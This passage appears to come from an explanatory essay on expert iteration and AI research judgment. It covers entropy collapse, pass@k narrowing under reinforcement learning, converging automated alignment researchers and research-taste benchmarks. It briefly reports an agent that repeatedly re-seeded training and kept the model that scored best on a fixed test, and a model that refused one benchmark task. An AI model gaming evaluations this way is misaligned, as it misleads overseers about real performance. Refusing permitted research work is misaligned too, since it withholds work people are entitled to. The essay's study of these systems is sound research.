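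P(s, a) = 0.75·p_a + 0.25·η_a

Here p_a is the network's probability for move a, and η_a comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. At the paper's setting of 0.03, most of the noise lands on a few moves, and these change from one search to the next.

Suppose D receives 20% of the noise in the third search above. Its prior rises from 0.06% to about 5%, and the search again gives it roughly 12 simulations. If those go badly, the search moves on and D's target stays below 1%. If they go well, D gets more simulations and its target rises. The noise therefore does little harm when the network was right and lets the loop correct the network when it was wrong.

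AlphaGo Zero also sampled the first 30 moves of each training game in proportion to their visit counts, so that its games reached different positions.

These safeguards depend on a list of every legal move and a quick way to test an unlikely one. Nobody can list every possible research proposal, and the team with one GPU needs a week to test each one. Random noise in a language model's word probabilities is also more likely to produce a badly written proposal than a new idea.

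### Loss of entropy in language models

Entropy, −Σ p·log₂ p, measures in bits how widely a policy spreads its probabilities. A model that assigns 25% probability to each of four approaches to a problem has an entropy of 2 bits. If training raises one approach to 85% and lowers the others to 5% each, the entropy falls to 0.85 bits.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers often has this effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of variety mainly to the words in answers that scored above average, because training makes those words more likely. Greater loss also went with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well. Poor calibration would be a serious problem for research judgment, which relies on estimates such as the team's 30% for the filter.

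Some common remedies are weak. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that adding a fixed reward for entropy to the training objective isn't enough to prevent collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes earlier findings that raising the temperature, which makes the model choose less likely words more often, only postpones collapse.

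A more selective remedy did better. The model already predicts most words in a correct answer with near certainty, and training on them makes it more certain without teaching it much. When *UloRL* (2025) left these words out of training, entropy rose over time in three models, whereas it fell steadily under the ordinary method. But entropy over words is only a rough guide to the variety of ideas, since a model can describe the same plan in many ways.

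### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

A more direct test is to give a model many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher at k = 128 before training than after. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

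In an invented example, a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time before training. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to 0.1%, perhaps because the second problem needs an unusual approach that fails on most other problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 40% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues checked by hand that the original models weren't just guessing. Among the hardest school mathematics problems each model could solve, the original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model.

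They also tried several remedies. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly. A penalty for moving away from the original model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original's helped a little, but the original still did better, so lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Copying solutions from a stronger model raised pass@k at every k, but a model trained on its own search results has no stronger model to copy.

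Other tests with mathematics point the same way, though some are stronger evidence than others. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) reports that training with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, led to no newly solved test problems. The largest gains were on problems that the model already solved about 60% of the time, where a majority vote over its answers would have been correct. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects problems that the original models failed to solve, and three models trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer than 10% of them with 1,024 attempts per problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633, but the test had 30 problems, so this is a difference of one problem.

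Later work found cases where training does expand what a model can solve:

- *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that searches for information. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its best score in two attempts was higher than the original model's best in 16.
- *AuXSpec* (2026) concerns writing formal descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 attempts, the model solved 96.3% of problems after reinforcement learning and 85.7% before. It solved 33 problems that only the trained version could solve and lost one.
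- *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective. The resulting model solved three competition problems that neither the original nor a GRPO-trained version solved, and it missed none that they solved.

The *KARL* test stops at 16 attempts, fewer than the original models needed to overtake the trained ones in most of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues. The *AuXSpec* result is stronger because it goes up to 256 attempts, although the gap was narrowing by then. *AuXSpec* also cites an earlier finding that long reinforcement learning expands a model's range most where the starting model is weak. This may explain much of the disagreement, since a model already trained on a lot of mathematics has more rare solutions to lose than one that is new to its task.

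Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that discovery should reward the best attempt instead of the average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) supports this argument. It trains on the best of k answers and reports that doing so preserves variety and solves more problems.

The team with one GPU can test only one proposal this week, so pass@256 hardly matters yet. A narrower model that is right more often is more useful to the team. The narrowness becomes a problem in the next round, when the amplifier has to find an improvement among whatever proposals are left.

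### Automated researchers with the same starting point

Research agents can converge even when nobody trains them on their results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the AI safety problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, which are often wrong, so that it does as well as if the labels had been correct. A score of 0 means the strong model only matches its weak teacher, and 1 means it matches a version trained on correct labels.

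Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents shared findings and code, and reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. Each agent started with its own deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight.

Wen and colleagues then ran nine agents without these directions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents quickly settled on similar ideas, and their final score was almost triple the human one, which puts it below 0.7. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families of methods, and the team measured variety by calculating the entropy across the agents at each stage. The starting directions prevented the quick collapse in entropy that occurred without them, when the agents gathered around a few approaches such as self-training.

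Each condition had only one team of nine, so luck may explain some of the difference in score. But the experiment is a clear example of copies of one model making the same choices. The agents' weights never changed, and training them on the winning ideas would probably have narrowed the search further.

When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments, the pool was still skewed towards self-training. Extra sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed when the agents tried them.

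Every submission was scored on the same test examples, so the score had lasting quirks. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the version that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation. This is a small expert iteration loop that selects for a lucky match with the test. Test data from other subjects gave a better check. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on code.

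In the August study by Chen and colleagues, giving five agents five different ideas from human researchers did not improve their results, so the benefit of different starting points may not be general. The variety of methods stayed at about half its possible maximum and drifted down slightly, while scores kept rising and reached about 80% of their final level in the first quarter of a run. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to another training method about halfway through because it worked better, so they could still leave a favourite approach when the results were against it. The August agents used a newer model, had a shared survey of the literature and could test an idea in half an hour, any of which might have made assigned directions less useful. The human ideas were also more specific than the vague directions used in April.

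### How varied are model ideas compared with human ones?

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. The researchers worked out which four to eight earlier studies had probably led to each paper, gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those studies, and asked for a new idea. Another model then sorted the human and model ideas by the gap they addressed and the method they proposed, with seven categories for each.

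| | Human ideas | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap: separate lines of work need connecting | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Variety of gaps (1 is the maximum) | 0.926 | 0.550 to 0.758 |
| Variety of methods (1 is the maximum) | 0.920 | 0.723 to 0.879 |

Variety here is entropy divided by its largest possible value. People proposed a specific change, such as replacing one part of a method, more often than models did. Replacement was the main operation in 9.1% of human ideas and 0.9% of ideas from the two models the team examined in detail.

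The individual ideas could still be good. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were rated slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, but they were narrower as a set. A judge that scores one proposal at a time would not detect that narrowness.

Turning on the models' reasoning modes made the narrowing worse. Qwen3-8B proposed connecting separate lines of work 71.1% of the time with reasoning on and 49.7% with it off, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 59.1% of the time with it on and 52.2% with it off. Giving the models summaries of the full papers didn't widen the range of ideas either. Using several models may not help much, because Qwen's and DeepSeek's ideas for the same paper resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea.

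The task probably exaggerates the gap. Anyone given six related papers and asked for one idea is likely to combine them, whereas the original researchers could also draw on failed experiments and years of other reading. The comparison also sets ideas from thousands of human teams against sets of ideas that each came from a single model. But a loop would also sample its proposals from a single model, so it would start with this level of variety.

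### Adding variety from outside

Different starting points may be the easiest remedy. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares people and models on general idea generation, not research. The models' first ideas were close together, and newer models' were closer still. But over ten successive ideas, a model moved into new categories as fast as a person did. Asking a model to answer as various ordinary people spread its first ideas much further apart, more than asking it to answer as various creative people did. This fits what happened to the nine agents in April.

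Another remedy is to reject familiar proposals. When Chen and colleagues' August agents could use only methods that a language-model judge considered novel, the novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. With the filter, the agents found different ideas, but given the mixed results described earlier, these were not reliably better.

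Neither remedy has gone through repeated rounds of training, but a robotics experiment has tested added variety in a full expert iteration loop, using best-of-n instead of tree search. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, trained a simulated robot to unload boxes from a truck by imitating a planning program. The planner often has several good ways to pick up the next box, but ordinary recording keeps only one for each situation. In one situation, ten samples from a policy trained on ordinary recordings all approached the same grasp. When the training data included ten choices per situation but was the same total size, the policy's samples reached three of the four possible grasps.

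The ordinary policy did better with 100 samples than with 10, but still far worse than the varied policy with 10. Over rounds of expert iteration, the ordinary policy succeeded more often but hardly got faster, because its samples were so similar that the search had little to choose between. The varied policy both succeeded more often and got faster. Adding random noise to the ordinary policy helped the search at first, but in later rounds the policy learned to copy the imprecise movements, and both speed and success fell.

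Collecting the varied examples for the better method took about 30 times as much computing, and success still fell slightly in later rounds. Chew Chia and colleagues attribute the decline partly to imperfect copying and partly to shrinking variety, because only the first policy had learned from several choices per situation. A research loop would probably need new variety in every round, from people, other models or different starting instructions.

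## How good is the research judgment of current models?

When given a problem, the best models of late 2026 use experiments more efficiently than specialists do. The evidence that they can choose good problems is much weaker, and we can't tell from their scores whether expert iteration produced the skill.

### TasteVal: who needs fewer experiments?

Jaffe and Sherburn separated judgment from coding by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to do next. The Coder, which is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The Researcher sees its score on validation data but not on the hidden test.

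The eight tasks come from AI development, for example choosing training text or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch and keep them secret. They paid 24 researchers, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, to attempt the tasks with the same Coder and budget. At least two people tried each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

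The compute multiplier is the computing time the expert took to reach the weaker attempt's final score, divided by the time the model took to reach it. The performance multiplier compares final scores regardless of computing time, on a scale where a deliberately naive submission gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
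| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37. It is wide because a model's multiplier can vary greatly from task to task, and Opus 5.5 has results for only seven tasks because it refused the eighth. The intervals for Fable 5.1 (1.72), GPT-6 Astra (1.60) and Opus 5.0 all include 1, so those models may be no better than the experts. However, each model's figure averages six runs per task, while the baseline is the best of at least two experts, so a typical expert would score below 1.

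The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. Final performance has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change in pace.

Both trends can hold because scores rise slowly late in a run, so a small lead in the final score can mean a large saving in computing time. Suppose that doubling the computing time raises a score by 12%. A model that finishes a 40-hour run 14% above the expert would then have passed the expert's final score after about 18 hours, a multiplier of 2.2. The time saved matters to a laboratory with too few GPUs, but a team that has one week and wants the best score it can get would gain only the 14%.

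### Is this taste?

Jaffe and Sherburn chose TasteVal's problems themselves, and scoring a submission usually takes less than 10 minutes and has little noise. If Wei is right that experiment design is the straightforward part of research, TasteVal measures the easier part. The heading "AIs are good at the type of research taste we can measure" in the newsletter *AI #189* (2026) implies a similar reservation.

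The models' solutions were not very original. A language model sorted 540 of the submissions that models had marked as final and found none with a main component that was new to the literature. But the experts' submissions had none either. Of these, 72% combined published parts and only 8% changed one of the parts structurally. A well-defined task with forty GPU hours may not require invention, so this is weak evidence about whether models can invent.

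A clear score also seems to help. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the validation data, so the model had to invent its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts also had the scoring rule, and it isn't known how much slower they would have been without it.

The experts were better at telling whether a result was real or just noise. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

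Models have also been slow to improve at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments from the same run. The newest models have closed about half the gap between simply repeating the last score and the best possible forecast. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of it until 2030. Efficiency has improved much faster, so the gain probably comes more from reacting well to results than from knowing beforehand which experiment will work.

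Skill at choosing problems has not been measured, but it makes a large difference to forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how fast AI will advance, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments.

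### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested smaller decisions that came up in its own research. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. The sessions ran from January to March 2026. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

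Anthropic says the comparison isn't like-for-like, because it deliberately picked moments where the human choice could have been better. That selection can change the win rate a lot. Suppose a model and a researcher each choose well 80% of the time, independently of each other. Among the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will have the better step at least 80% of the time. So a 64% win rate could come from a model with worse judgment than the researcher's. It could also come from a model with better judgment, because the chosen moments were probably harder than usual.

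The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments. But the judge was also a Claude model, and it may have favored the newer models' suggestions partly for their style.

### Good designs for weaker questions

TasteVal sets the research problem in advance, so it can't compare skill at designing research with skill at choosing questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) measured the two separately in political science. Its test, SnyderBench, gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in the same field.

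Graders saw a model's proposal beside a condensed Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Some graders were PhD candidates and others were language models. They answered two questions:

- Which design would answer its own research question more convincingly?
- If nobody knew the answers yet, which study would teach us more about something important?

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, a comparison that can't separate the policy's effect from other differences between the states. From January 2026, almost all new frontier models beat Snyder's published work on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, situations where an accident or a rule divides people into groups almost as a deliberate experiment would.

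The models mostly lost on the importance of their questions. Hall and Myers note, however, that their human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better. They wonder whether the quality of a political science question is well-defined, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. Random disagreement would push the results towards an even split, so it can't by itself explain why the models lost, but a shared preference among the language-model graders could.

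The design result also has limits. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models could draw on methods developed since. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so the graders could only judge whether a design looked convincing. Hall studied under Snyder and wrote papers with him, although he and Myers chose graders who didn't know Snyder's work well.

### Proposals against the next year's papers

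*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judged research proposals by what researchers did next instead of by graders' opinions. The team gave language-model agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with the papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

Another language model summarised each proposal and paper by its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and a third checked which of these matched. Matches on rarer elements counted for more. The 2026 papers matched one another on only about 11% to 14% of this weighted total, which was taken as the human level. The agents reached 18% of that level on average, and 26% of it on the literature they cited. They remained far below the human level even when they wrote up to 17 times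 as many proposals.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the agents find the directions a field is working on but rarely arrive at its concrete approaches. This differs from the pattern in SnyderBench, where design was the stronger part. When agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash could read one another's proposals, they covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers on automated research, but only about half of the combinations of task and method.

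But a research direction is much broader than a specific problem. In machine learning systems, agents using the same model and working from assigned topics matched the specific problem of 1.8% of the human papers and the approach of 0.1%. People matched 28% and 4%, so the agents were far behind on both, and proportionally further behind on approaches. The six models were mostly small or cheap, so the results may not apply to a model like Opus 5.5.

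A proposal that nobody else pursued might be a missed opportunity, so Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing the source. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals without a human counterpart did worst on expected success. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings, so the matching score is a poor guide to quality when comparing models. The reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers came from an AI, which may have influenced their ratings.

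An earlier attempt, *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025), ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over their first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 then compared the papers in pairs, using summaries that left out the results, and all three were about equally bad at predicting the ranking.

The test had no human baseline, and it included no clear failures because every paper had at least 20 citations. Training might also have changed the result, since it clearly improved Tong and colleagues' citation judge.

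### Why design scores run ahead

*TastyBench* distinguishes tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting results) from strategic taste (choosing the problem). Models, like human researchers, get feedback on tactical choices much sooner than on strategic ones. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, so it got a result roughly every two GPU hours and could abandon a bad choice the same day. The automated safety researchers that beat human ideas got a result every half hour. To measure strategic taste, *TastyBench* had to count papers' citations over 15 months, and their authors' prestige or computing budget may have affected the counts.

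This also helps explain why the models in IdeaTaste did so badly on approaches. Their agents had 20 steps to search the literature and write, and couldn't test anything. The people who wrote the 2026 papers had presumably tested several approaches and dropped the ones that failed. An approach found through months of trial and error is hard for a person or a model to guess in advance.

Feedback during the task can't explain the result on SnyderBench, where the models ran no studies and still won on design. The difference may come from what a model can learn beforehand. Textbooks and published criticism explain clearly why one design supports a conclusion about causes and another doesn't, so a model can learn rules that apply to new studies. Few sources explain as clearly why a question matters, and experts disagree about the answer. Even in Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which focuses on cases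 where researchers agree, the researchers' estimated agreement with the labels is only 77%.

### What do the scores say about the loop?

At least one amplifier, more thinking, seems to improve experiment design as judged by measured results. On six of the TasteVal tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and higher still at the maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then made the model keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This raised the multiplier by another 38%, but the interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so there may have been no improvement. The model now often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment.

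The model's weights were the same in all these runs, so a high score on TasteVal reflects both the fast policy and any search the model does during the run. Expert iteration, however, is meant to improve the fast policy itself.

Laboratories' public statements do not explain how their models learned to choose experiments. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could teach a model to choose which problems to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn, who work outside the large laboratories, write that developers may not yet be training for experimental taste directly, in which case the trend would be a by-product of general improvement. The *TastyBench* team suspected that laboratories had better internal tests of this skill than outsiders could build. A developer could also train on such a test, but none of these statements describes a developer doing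 so.

A rising score on a test of research judgment would not show whether expert iteration caused the improvement. A new model usually differs from the last in its data, its size, its practice at coding and how long it reasons, and any of these could make it better at choosing experiments. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. We would expect this pattern if research taste improved along with general ability, but also if several developers were running expert iteration on many kinds of task at once. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to compare two versions of one model, at the same reasoning effort, that differ only in expert iteration. TasteVal can't separate them because it compares released models.
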